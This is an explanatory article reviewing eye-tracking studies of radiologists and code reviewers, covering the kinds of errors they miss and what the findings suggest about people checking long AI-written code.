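# What Eye-Tracking Studies of Expert Reviewers Show About Checking AI Output

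## What reviewers are asked to find and what eye tracking records

In expert review, a trained person checks finished material and can pass it, correct it or send it back. Radiologists read scans for signs of disease, programmers read each other's code before it goes into use, and mathematicians referee proofs. Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes since the 1960s, and programmers' eyes more recently, largely to learn why trained people miss errors that are obvious once someone points them out.

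AI systems now produce much of the material that people have to approve, and they produce it in bulk. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. The inspection studies used far smaller samples. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. At ten minutes per 77 lines, one person would need more than 1,100 hours to review Sumner's program. Because the studies tested scans and short files, their findings can be applied to long AI output only by inference.

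People are bad at knowing where they have looked, so asking reviewers is a poor substitute for tracking their eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) cites several studies in which radiologists said they had scanned a chest X-ray adequately, although they had never looked directly at large parts of the lungs.

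### How an eye tracker works

Most current trackers shine infrared light onto the eye and film the pupil along with the light's small reflection on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to the reflection, and software converts that shift into a point on the screen, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Because eyes differ, each person first looks at a set of known points so that the software can adjust the conversion. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, used nine such points before tracking readers of mammograms (breast X-rays), and recorded their gaze 250 times a second.

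An eye tracker records a list of screen coordinates and times, which software divides into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a moment, usually a fifth of a second or more, when the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump from one fixation to the next. Researchers choose the minimum length of a fixation. Khojah and colleagues required more than 200 milliseconds, while Wolfe and colleagues accepted 50. This makes fixation counts from different laboratories hard to compare.

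Researchers mark regions of interest on the material, such as a box around a tumour or around one function in a file. Dwell time is how long the gaze spends on one region, usually added up over all visits. Coverage is the share of the material that came close enough to the point of gaze to be inspected. It is a less direct measurement than dwell time because it depends on what counts as close enough, which depends on how vision works away from the point of gaze.

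### What the eye takes in around a fixation

Sharp vision comes from the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina where the light-sensitive cells for fine detail are most densely packed. Vision researchers measure distance from the point of gaze in degrees of visual angle. For someone sitting 50 centimetres from a screen, one degree covers a little under 9 millimetres of it.

Vision becomes less detailed with distance from the fovea. It is also limited by crowding, in which a letter that a person can read to one side of their gaze becomes hard to identify when other letters are next to it. Attention is a further limit, which Wu and Wolfe illustrate with a clock face that has one numeral out of sequence. A reader looking at the centre of the face can make out any of the numerals but may need more than one fixation to find the wrong one.

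The useful field of view is the area in which a person can do the task at hand, and its size depends on the task. For lung nodules, small round shadows that may be early cancers, one study by the radiologist Harold Kundel's group put its radius at 3.5 degrees. In another experiment, which showed each film for only 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze. A circle with a radius of 3.5 degrees has more than five times the area of one with a radius of 1.5 degrees, so the same recording can yield very different coverage figures depending on the radius used. Wu and Wolfe advise caution with any absolute figure and put more trust in comparisons, such as whether reviewers looked at more of an image under one condition than another. Because code and formulas are dense with small characters, crowding should make the useful field for a wrong operator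 much narrower than for a nodule, though this is an inference from the experiments on vision.

People pick up some information outside the fovea. Kundel (2007) reports in *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging* that ten radiologists who saw films for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, still recognised 70% of the abnormalities, against 97% with unlimited time. Detection depended heavily on how conspicuous the abnormality was. In a similar study of lung cancers, viewers found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones in a quarter of a second, against 98% and 74% with unlimited time.

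A coverage map counts tissue near a reader's gaze as inspected, but a reviewer can look close to something without processing it. In the mammogram study by Wolfe and colleagues, even when a reader's gaze was less than 2 degrees from a tumour, the chance that one of the next three saccades would go to it was only about one in three.

### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine, working with Dennis Carmody, proposed sorting missed nodules by where the reviewer had looked and for how long. In a search error, the reviewer never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, the reviewer looked at it only briefly and did not register it. In a decision error, the reviewer looked at it for a long time but judged it harmless. The scheme has since spread beyond medicine. For example, *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, an eye-tracking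 study of people checking aircraft engine blades for defects, uses the same three categories.

Wolfe and colleagues used fixed rules to classify missed tumours. They drew a box around each tumour and checked whether any saccade had landed inside the box or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. If none had, they called the miss a search error. Otherwise, they added up the dwell time on the tumour and called the miss a recognition error if the total was below 480 milliseconds and a decision error if it was above.

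Some such cut-off makes sense because recognition and deliberation take different amounts of time. When Carmody and colleagues told viewers exactly where on a film to look, nodule detection stopped improving after about 180 milliseconds. Yet in free search, radiologists looked much longer at some nodules that they went on to miss. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) gives average viewing times from the group's earlier work. Radiologists spent 2.44 seconds on missed tumours, 2.76 seconds on reported ones and 0.51 seconds on regions with no tumour, so something about the missed tumours evidently held their gaze.

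The exact cutoff is much less clear, and even the original value is in some doubt. Wolfe and colleagues give the 1978 figure as 480 milliseconds, while Brunyé and colleagues give 600 milliseconds, with the gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. They may be drawing on different publications by the same group. Later work moved towards one second. Krupinski and colleagues describe a criterion of 1,000 milliseconds, and Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, call one second the generally accepted limit. The textbook chapter *Visual Search* uses 800 milliseconds and calls the value "somewhat arbitrary".

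An invented example shows how the sorting works and how much it depends on the cut-off. A function should convert kelvin to Celsius by subtracting 273.15, but the submitted code adds it, and four reviewers approve the file.

| Reviewer | Gaze near the faulty line | Cut-off 480 ms | Cut-off 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nearest fixation ten lines away | Search error | Search error |
| B | One fixation of 220 ms | Recognition error | Recognition error |
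| C | Six fixations over two visits, 1,900 ms in all | Decision error | Decision error |
| D | Three fixations over two visits, 700 ms in all | Decision error | Recognition error |

All four reviewers let the same bug through, and an ordinary record of the review would show four identical approvals. Highlighting the line might have helped reviewer A. Reviewer C studied the line and accepted it, so prompting C to look again may do little, and a test that runs the function would do more. Reviewer D's category depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

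### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a way of scoring decisions made on uncertain evidence. A hit is a real error that the reviewer flags, a miss is a real error that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is sound material that the reviewer flags. The theory counts false alarms as well as misses because a reviewer could avoid every miss by flagging everything. Sensitivity is the share of real errors flagged. The decision threshold is how suspicious a reviewer must be before flagging something.

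Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 functions, of which 50 contain a bug.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20 | 30 | 19 | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Low threshold | 35 | 15 | 95 | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Better discrimination | 35 | 15 | 19 | 70% | 2% | 2.6 |

The last column gives d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells faulty code from sound code, regardless of how readily they flag code. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the first reviewer, d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.8. The second reviewer catches 15 more bugs than the first, but only by flagging code more readily, which also produces 76 more false alarms. Only the third reviewer is better than the first at telling faulty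 code from sound code.

The first row is close to real screening. Kundel cites a study of more than 49,000 women in which mammogram readers missed an average of 60% of the cancers and wrongly reported cancer in 2% of women.

If a study doesn't count false alarms, a harmful procedure can look harmless. Carmody and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists viewed each chest film as six separate sections, in the hope of covering it more fully. The radiologists found only as many nodules as they did with the whole film in view, and they made 37% more false alarms.

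Lowering the threshold turns some decision errors into hits, because the reviewer already suspected a problem, but it doesn't help with lines the reviewer never looked at.

### Limits of the method

Gaze data show where a person looked but not what they understood. People can look at one thing while attending to another, which Brunyé and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of the method. They also object to treating a long dwell as proof of recognition, since a person may look at something for a long time because they cannot tell what it is. They suggest pairing eye tracking with spoken commentary or written annotations, so that reviewers state what they have noticed.

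A single cut-off for every error and every reviewer is hard to defend. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of how people miss further targets after finding a first, points out that different abnormalities need different dwell times for recognition. Skill matters too. In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, Nodine and Mello-Thoms linked a dwell of 1,000 milliseconds to true detections among mammography specialists but found no such link among trainees. A cut-off taken from X-rays probably suits text even less well. Someone reading a dense line of code may need more than a second just to parse it, so the cut-off would count some failures of comprehension as decision errors. No study cited here has measured the right value for code or proofs.

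Samples are small. Manning and colleagues recruited seven radiologists but tracked the eyes of only four. In an earlier mammogram study that Wolfe and colleagues set out to compare with their own, three experts missed a total of eight cancers, so a quarter of the misses is two cancers. Wolfe and colleagues tested 24 readers but had to discard the data of seven because of failed recordings.

Precision is a particular problem for text. The 1.5-degree margin that suits a tumour covers about 13 millimetres on either side of the centre at normal reading distance. In a typical code editor, this covers two or three lines above and below, so the tracker could record a reviewer as looking at a faulty line when they were looking at the line next to it. One of the regions that Khojah and colleagues analysed was only two lines long.

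Scrolling also complicates eye tracking, because the tracker records a position on the screen while the material moves underneath it. Radiologists scroll through CT scans as stacks of images, so researchers have to record the depth in the stack along with the position of the eyes. Wu and Wolfe wrote in 2019 that the right studies for applying the three-way sorting to such stacks had not been done. A reviewer of a large program scrolls, folds sections away, searches for names and jumps between files, and the recording software has to log each of these actions to determine which line the reviewer was looking at. Khojah and colleagues avoided much of this problem by making every file self-contained and removing the lines that depended on other files.

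## Parts of the material that reviewers never look at

Expert radiologists look directly at an average of only 15–20% of a medical image, as Sheridan and Reingold (2017) report in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*. Novices look at more of the image, take longer and find less. Experts can skip most of an X-ray because they have learned what normal tissue looks like, and their search errors happen when they skip the wrong part. The same habit could be much riskier when the material is a stack of several hundred images or a computer program.

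### How experts choose where to look

The three main models of expert search in radiology all start with a fast overview that flags odd regions, followed by close inspection. They differ mainly in whether the overview happens once or continues.

In the global-focal search model, which Nodine and Kundel proposed in 1987, the reader first takes in the whole image, using vision outside the fovea. The reader compares this impression with schemas, which are memories of how normal and abnormal images look, then looks directly at any spot that departs from the schema and examines it in detail. The reader then takes in the whole image again and may notice another region to examine. The reader repeats this cycle until they have enough evidence for a diagnosis.

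In Richard Swensson's two-stage detection model, from 1980, training gives the reader a perceptual filter that screens out normal anatomy before attention. The reader then judges each remaining feature and decides whether to report it. The reader never returns to what the filter removed, so a tumour that is screened out will be missed. Swensson wrote both stages as a signal detection model and used it to simulate how radiologists trade hits against false alarms.

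The holistic model, which Kundel's group set out in 2007, describes two modes of search. An expert starts in a fast holistic mode, taking in the whole image, then adds a slower "search-to-find" mode, checking the places that stood out and scanning for anything the first look missed. Both modes can run at once, so someone studying one spot may still notice something elsewhere. Novices lack the practice that the holistic mode requires and depend mostly on search-to-find.

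Expert readers fixate many cancers too soon to have searched the image thoroughly, which is one reason to believe that they use some kind of overview. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, report that readers fixated 57% of breast cancers and 33% of lung cancers within the first second. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd, and expertise with chest X-rays does not transfer directly to mammograms. This suggests that radiologists learn how particular kinds of image should look but get little better at searching in general.

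An expert who knew where tumours tend to grow could also reach them quickly without an overview. Litchfield and Donovan tried to isolate the effect of the first glimpse in an experiment that Sheridan and Reingold describe. They showed experts and novices either a medical image or a mask for 250 milliseconds, then had them search the image through a small window that moved with their gaze. The glimpse made neither group more accurate, and in some cases it made them worse. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the window, with a radius of 2.5 degrees, blocked an overview that normally continues throughout the search. If so, the result does not refute the global-focal and holistic models, but the first glance matters less than one would infer from the speed figures.

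A glance may also not show a reader where an abnormality is. In one experiment, experts who saw images briefly could tell better than chance whether an abnormality was present, but they could only guess where it was, so they would still have had to search for it.

### How much of a lung scan radiologists search

A detailed CT scan of the lungs contains about nine million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, according to *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015). A nodule 4 to 10 millimetres across fills 77 to 1,200 of them.

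*Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Rubin et al., 2015) measured how much of this volume radiologists search. The researchers inserted 157 synthetic nodules, each 5 millimetres across, at random places in 40 lung scans, so they knew exactly where each one was. They asked thirteen radiologists to find all the nodules and tracked their gaze and scrolling as they read the scans.

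The researchers counted lung tissue as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, or about 3 centimetres, of any point where the reader's gaze landed. They based this radius on their results, in which 990 of the 992 nodules that readers correctly detected fell within it. Diagnostic Imaging quotes the team as saying that readers had a less than 1% chance of detecting a nodule that stayed outside it.

By this measure, the radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan. Their gaze nevertheless came close to far more than 26.7% of the nodules:

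| | Lowest reader | Highest reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules that came within 50 pixels of the gaze | 55% | 91% | 75% |
| Share of those nodules that the reader reported | 47% | about 83% | 65% |
| Share of all nodules that the reader reported | 30% | 73% | 49% |

The quarter of the lung counted as searched contained three-quarters of the nodules. It would have contained roughly a quarter of them if the readers had pointed their eyes without regard to the nodules. The most likely explanation is that readers noticed something outside the fovea and then looked at it, as the three models predict. A reader who notices a nodule to one side of their gaze will normally look at it before reporting it, so almost every detected nodule ends up near a gaze point, however far away the reader first noticed it. The readers probably got some information from much more of the lung than the 26.7%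 counted as searched. In *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery*, Rubin, Tall and colleagues found that the distance at which readers could notice a nodule depended on its size and the complexity of the tissue around it.

On the averages in the table, readers looked near 75% of the nodules and reported 65% of those, or 49% of all nodules. If they had looked near every nodule and recognised them at the same rate, they would have found 65%. That would be a useful gain, but about a third of the nodules would still have gone unreported, and the ones readers didn't look near may have been harder to recognise than the rest.

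Readers who searched more of the lung found more nodules. The correlation between coverage and detection rate was 0.62, so coverage accounted for about 38% of the variation in detection rates. That estimate is rough because there were only 13 readers. Making a reader search more of the lung also might not help, since the readers who covered more may have been better in other ways.

### Scrolling in one place or scanning each slice

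In *Searching in Three Dimensions* (2011), Drew, Vo and colleagues gave five radiologists three minutes for each of 12 shortened lung scans. Some made a single pass through the slices and others went up and down repeatedly, but all tended to hold their eyes still while scrolling. They never looked directly at almost half of the nodules they missed. The researchers suspected that a reader who pauses on a slice may later overestimate how much of it they searched.

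A later study by Drew's group sorted readers into "drillers" and "scanners". A driller keeps their eyes on one region of the lung and scrolls quickly through its full depth before moving to the next. A scanner looks over a whole slice before moving to the next one. Drillers found 60% of the nodules, and scanners found 48%. Drillers also covered more of the lung, according to the review *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*.

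Practice could explain part of that gap. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that the drillers read about 45 chest CT scans a week and the scanners about 20. *Characteristics of expert search behavior in volumetric medical image interpretation* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tracked the eye movements of 50 radiologists with a wide range of experience. Drilling was still associated with better accuracy after allowing for experience, and coverage strongly predicted accuracy.

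Williams and colleagues also found that experience was unrelated to the usual signs of a fast overview, such as long saccades, low coverage and an early first look at the nodule. They concluded that the overview may matter relatively little in a stack, because readers can't take in the whole stack at a glance. The readers who do better on a stack look at more of it, whereas experts do better on an X-ray while looking at less of the image.

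Readers can form an overview of a stack only by scrolling through it. In *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents*, participants thought aloud as they read. They mostly picked up the general features of a scan during long runs through more than half of the slices, and analysed those features while moving back and forth over a few.

Drilling isn't always better. Williams and Drew report that it was no more accurate on scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Zhang and Eckstein (2026), in *When to Drill and When to Scan*, trace the difference to the size of the target. They built a mathematical model of the best possible searcher, given how vision weakens with distance from the fovea, and compared it with 12 people. For a larger target, visible in peripheral vision, the model mostly drilled, and people with little time did better by drilling. For a small target,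 hard to see outside the fovea, the model alternated between the two methods, and people with more time did better by scanning.

A wrong character in a program is closer to the small target. This suggests that a reviewer should read each screen of code thoroughly before scrolling on, though none of these studies tested the idea on code. Drilling may also depend on a cue that code lacks. As a radiologist scrolls, a nodule pops in and out of view while a blood vessel continues from slice to slice, and Williams and Drew think drillers may use this difference to tell them apart.

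### The first scan in code review

Programmers also tend to start with an overview. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues gave five graduate students six C programs of 12 to 23 lines each. The researchers had planted one logical defect in each program, and the students knew this. After hearing what a program was meant to do, the students had up to five minutes to find its defect.

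The students usually read the whole program briefly from top to bottom before concentrating on particular parts. They looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. The researchers called this first reading the scan and measured it as the time a student took to read 80% of the nonblank lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 times the average, students needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. When it took longer than that, they found the defect in less than the average time.

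Uwano and colleagues reasoned that a reviewer who scans carefully can identify several suspicious lines, while one who hurries may miss the important ones and get stuck on others. The pattern comes from 27 usable reviews by five people, and nobody was assigned to scan quickly or slowly, so a student who understood the program better might have both read it steadily and found the defect sooner. The experiment provides little evidence about lines that reviewers never look at, because someone who has seen most of a 20-line program in the first third of the review has few lines left to overlook.

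*An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time* (Sharif, Falcone and Maletic, 2012) replicated an earlier experiment. It is one of several studies in which reviewers began with a scan, according to the summary of earlier work in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024). The same summary covers Begel and Vrzakova (2018), who found recurring patterns throughout reviews and linked them to different strategies. Experienced programmers follow the code's structure and jump around more than novices, who read more nearly line by line.

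In *Visual Expertise in Code Reviews* (2023), Hauser and colleagues applied the three radiology models to code. They tracked the eye movements of 15 novices and 8 experts reviewing six short C programs. The experts switched between scanning the program and examining errors closely, much as the global-focal model describes.

The 2024 study had 34 participants and counted the 16 with at least five years of programming experience as experts. Participants reviewed eight C++ samples of at most 50 lines each, and two of the samples contained no error. More experienced participants tended to find more of the errors, with a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers divided each person's viewing time into equal thirds and concluded that reviews move from a quick scan to detailed inspection.

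Their main evidence for these phases was that people made fewer fixations per second and more saccades as the review went on. The figures are hard to reconcile. The median number of fixations changed little, from 191 in the first third to 166 in the last, yet the reported fixation rate fell to a fifth of its starting value. The median number of saccades in the last third was 1,342, about eight for every fixation, when the two counts should be roughly equal. The researchers may have defined or calculated these measures unusually, but the figures as reported are weak evidence for the phases.

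The samples in the 2024 study were short enough to fit on one screen, but Hauser and colleagues point out that programmers usually handle programs of at least 10,000 lines. At 50 lines per screen, that would be 200 screens, not far from the about 300 slices in a lung scan. For long code, the CT results are probably a better guide than the X-ray results. A reviewer can't take in the program at a glance, and how much they catch should depend heavily on how much they look at.

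### Whether a logic error looks wrong

An overview works on a scan because abnormal tissue usually looks abnormal. A nodule, for example, is a round spot where the radiologist expects none. Code can be wrong without looking unusual, as were two of the programs in Uwano's experiment.

Both programs use a counter, `i`, that starts at 0 and goes up by one each time a loop repeats. The first program adds up five numbers that the user types in. Its loop correctly runs while `i < 5`, because the counter then takes five values, from 0 to 4. The second program should add up the whole numbers from 1 to `max`, but its loop runs while `i < max`, so it stops before adding `max` itself. If `max` is 4, the program returns 6 instead of 10. The two conditions have the same form, so even a reviewer who has seen many loops can't tell from their appearance which one is faulty. The reviewer has to work out what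 the loop does and compare that with what the program is supposed to do.

Two of the other planted defects were omissions. One program never set its running total to zero at the start, and another left out a conversion between number types, so the average came out rounded. An omission may leave no odd-looking line to draw the reviewer's eye. Omissions also make search errors hard to define, because researchers have to choose which existing line to treat as the error's location.

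When Uwano and colleagues played the students' eye movements back to them, one student said they had assumed a piece of input code was correct "because it is written in a typical way". Another said they hadn't checked a loop's condition, which was risky because in three of the six programs the defect was in the logic that controlled a loop or a choice between two outcomes. A programmer who passes over normal-looking code has much weaker evidence that it is right than a radiologist has that normal-looking lung is healthy.

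Some code errors do look wrong. One student felt that something was wrong with a particular loop, and another couldn't understand why a variable had been set up as it was. Experienced programmers may also recognise familiar sections of code as units, as chess experts do with groups of pieces. Sheridan and Reingold discuss this recognition, called chunking, as a possible basis for the radiologist's overview. In code, chunking would help a reviewer spot an unfamiliar construction, but it could also lead them to accept a familiar one with a single wrong character.

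The 2024 study by Hauser and colleagues offers an indirect test, because the researchers designed logical errors that would not be obvious at first glance. The table gives the median time reviewers spent on the erroneous lines, and the median number of visits to them, in each third of the review.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: time on erroneous lines | 3.0 s | 10.2 s | 4.0 s |
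| Novices: time on erroneous lines | 6.7 s | 4.9 s | 3.4 s |
| Experts: visits | 3.5 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Novices: visits | 4 | 8 | 5.5 |

Experts spent less time than novices on the lines with errors in the first third of the review, and looked at those lines most in the middle third. These figures fit a sequence in which experts first learn what the code does and then return to the lines that don't fit. If the errors had stood out to them as tumours do, they should have started studying them early, because their fixations in each third added up to about two minutes, which is ample time for an overview and a closer look at anything odd.

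That reading is tentative. The rise from the first third to the middle third was statistically significant for experts, but the changes among novices were not, and the problems with the fixation and saccade figures are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the table. An expert might also have noticed an error early and put off examining it. The time from opening the file to the first fixation on the error would be more informative, but Hauser and colleagues did not analyze it. A more direct test would be to show programmers a screen of code for a fifth of a second, as Kundel did with chest films, and ask whether it contained a bug. For an error like `i < max`, they should do no better than chance.

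Long AI-written code, like the CT stack, fills too many screens to take in at once. Where it follows the usual conventions, its faulty lines may also look like its sound ones, as with the logic error. No study described here measured what share of such code reviewers leave unread. If the findings from CT and short programs carry over, reviewers will skip the parts that look routine, and those parts will contain some of the errors.

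## Errors that reviewers look at and still miss

Getting reviewers to look at everything would prevent only some of their misses. Wu and Wolfe report that in 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used gaze data to classify the lung nodules that radiologists had missed. About 30% were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

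### How often each kind of miss occurs

Later studies of chest X-rays also found that readers look at most of the nodules they miss, but the studies differ on how long readers look. The four radiologists whose eyes Manning and colleagues tracked made no search errors, since they looked at every nodule they missed. They looked for an average of 3.1 seconds, and for more than one second in 65% of cases. Donovan and Litchfield (2013) tracked ten experts and counted 17% search errors, 48% recognition errors and 35% decision errors. Their paper, *Looking for cancer*, attributes the 70% figure to both Manning and colleagues and the 1978 study, although Manning's readers looked at every nodule they missed.

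The table compares these results with those of Drew and colleagues, whose five radiologists scrolled through shortened CT scans of the lungs.

| Study | Material | Never looked at | Looked at briefly | Looked at for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, Nodine and Carmody | Chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Manning and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Donovan and Litchfield (experts) | Chest X-rays | 17% | 48% | 35% |
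| Drew and colleagues | Lung CT scans | 46% | 44% | 9% |

*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, puts decision errors at 30–45% of all errors and calls them the most common kind. Two rows of the table fall outside that range. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that the three kinds of error are about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. The studies had few readers and used different cut-offs, so the exact shares are unreliable. In the X-ray studies, however, readers had consistently looked at 70% or more of the nodules they missed.

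The split between decision errors and recognition errors also depends on how fast people read. Donovan and Litchfield gave the same X-rays to ten third-year radiography students, who missed 78 nodules in total, and ten experts, who missed 77. The students made 42 decision errors and 23 recognition errors, while the experts made 27 decision errors and 37 recognition errors. The experts averaged 3.1 seconds on each nodule and the students 4.3 seconds. With a fixed cut-off of one second, a fast reader's wrong judgement is more likely to count as a recognition error, so the two groups may have been making much the same mistakes at different speeds.

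Donovan and Litchfield also tested ten people with no medical training. These novices looked at 87% of the nodules, close to the experts' 92%, but reported only 44%, compared with the experts' 73%. The experts were better mainly at judging what they were looking at. About 42% of the novices' fixations went to the middle of the chest, where normal anatomy can resemble a nodule, compared with 20% of the experts' fixations.

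### Why CT scans give a different split

Drew and colleagues found far fewer decision errors and far more search errors on CT scans than the X-ray studies did. They suggest that the artificial nodules they had inserted into clean scans may have been easy to identify once a reader looked at them. Real nodules might produce more decision errors.

The larger study by Rubin and colleagues also points to a high share of search errors. Its readers never looked near a quarter of the nodules, and these made up about half of all misses. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that search errors also vary with how a reader scrolls, at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

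At least three things could explain the difference. A stack contains much more material, so readers leave more of it unsearched. A small nodule appears on only a few slices, so a reader who keeps scrolling has little time to dwell on it. Nodules are also easier to judge in a stack, because ribs and blood vessels don't lie on top of them as they do in an X-ray.

The first two reasons should also apply to long programs, but the third has no obvious counterpart in code. If the comparison holds, reviewers of long programs will make more search errors than reviewers in experiments with one-screen samples, but not necessarily fewer decision errors on the lines they study.

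### What a long look at a missed error means

Wu and Wolfe interpret long or repeated looks at a target as a sign that the reader knew, "implicitly or explicitly", that it deserved attention but then made the wrong decision. Manning and colleagues tested another explanation, that the missed nodules were harder to see. They calculated how conspicuous each of 81 nodules was from its size, the sharpness of its edge and its contrast with the surrounding tissue. Conspicuity had almost no relation to how often the radiologists reported a nodule (R² = 0.005), and the missed nodules were about as conspicuous as the detected ones.

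Manning and colleagues concluded that the radiologists' mental template of a nodule was too similar to their template of normal anatomy. A sharper image would not help such a reader much. The researchers acknowledge that their nodules covered a limited range of size and contrast, so a stronger relation might have appeared with fainter ones. The equivalent in code review would be a reviewer who reads a faulty line closely and finds that it fits their idea of correct code.

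A long look can still serve as a warning. Manning's readers looked for more than one second 65% of the time when they wrongly passed a nodule, compared with 20% of the time when they correctly passed a healthy spot.

How useful gaze time is for finding missed nodules depends on how rare nodules are. If one in every 50 spots that a reader passes as healthy were really a nodule, about one in 16 of those the reader looked at for more than a second would be a nodule. That higher rate is a reason to check those spots again, and researchers have tried showing readers their own gaze to help them do so, but 15 of the 16 would still be healthy.

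Manning and colleagues suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before passing a spot as normal, the more likely they are to be wrong. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* describes one study in which every decision to pass a spot after more than three seconds was a mistake, but cautions against generalising from it. Long deliberation would probably be a weaker sign of error in code review, because a dense line takes a long time to read whether or not it is correct.

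### Eye and pupil responses to unreported nodules

Radiologists may respond to a nodule that they look at only briefly and don't report. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, asked six radiologists and six people with no medical training to search 18 chest CT scans. Nine scans were normal, and the other nine contained 16 nodules in total. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. The researchers compared how people looked at the missed nodules with how they looked at the same locations on the normal scans.

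| | Dwell time: missed nodule | Dwell time: normal tissue | Pupil area: missed nodule | Pupil area: normal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 228 ms | 175 ms | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels |
| Untrained people | 197 ms | 180 ms | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels |

Both differences were statistically significant among the radiologists, although the one in pupil size only narrowly (p = 0.04). Neither was significant among the untrained people. Pupils widen when a person is more alert, so DiGirolamo and colleagues concluded that the radiologists had detected the nodules unconsciously, and that their training had given them this ability.

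The radiologists looked at the missed nodules for only 53 milliseconds longer than at normal tissue, and 228 milliseconds is about the length of one fixation. By any of the usual cut-offs, misses after looks of that length are recognition errors, so the result is not evidence that the radiologists considered and rejected the nodules. Six untrained people are also too few to establish that training produced the effect. Gaze and pupil size alone can't rule out that a radiologist consciously noticed something briefly, dismissed it and forgot it.

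*Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023), reports a possible use for these responses. A machine-learning program that received only the gaze and arousal measurements, not the scan, located 78% of the missed nodules. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, so the figure is hard to interpret.

### Missing a gorilla in a lung scan

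A reviewer can also miss something large and plainly visible because their attention is on another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, which Simons and Chabris published in 1999, people watched a video of a ball game and counted one team's passes. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

People are more likely to notice something unexpected when it resembles what they are looking for, and less likely when it resembles what they are ignoring. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. They were more likely to notice an unexpected shape if it was dark grey than if it was light grey. When people tracked the white shapes instead, they noticed the light grey shape more often.

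Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan. Afterwards, they asked increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had noticed. Twenty of the 24 had missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and all of them missed it.

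### Missing a cancer while searching for another

Radiologists never have to report gorillas, so missing one may not mean they would miss a disease. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, therefore used a real medical finding. They gave 50 radiologists seven chest CT scans and told them to mark every lung nodule at least 3 millimetres across. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules. After that scan, the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, then asked specifically about breast cancer and swollen lymph nodes.

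In a second study, 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan online, along with a normal one. They were asked to tick every abnormality they saw, using a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes.

| Instruction | Radiologists | Missed the breast tumour | Missed the swollen lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all lung nodules | 50 | 66% | 30% |
| Tick abnormalities on a list | 30 | 3% | 10% |

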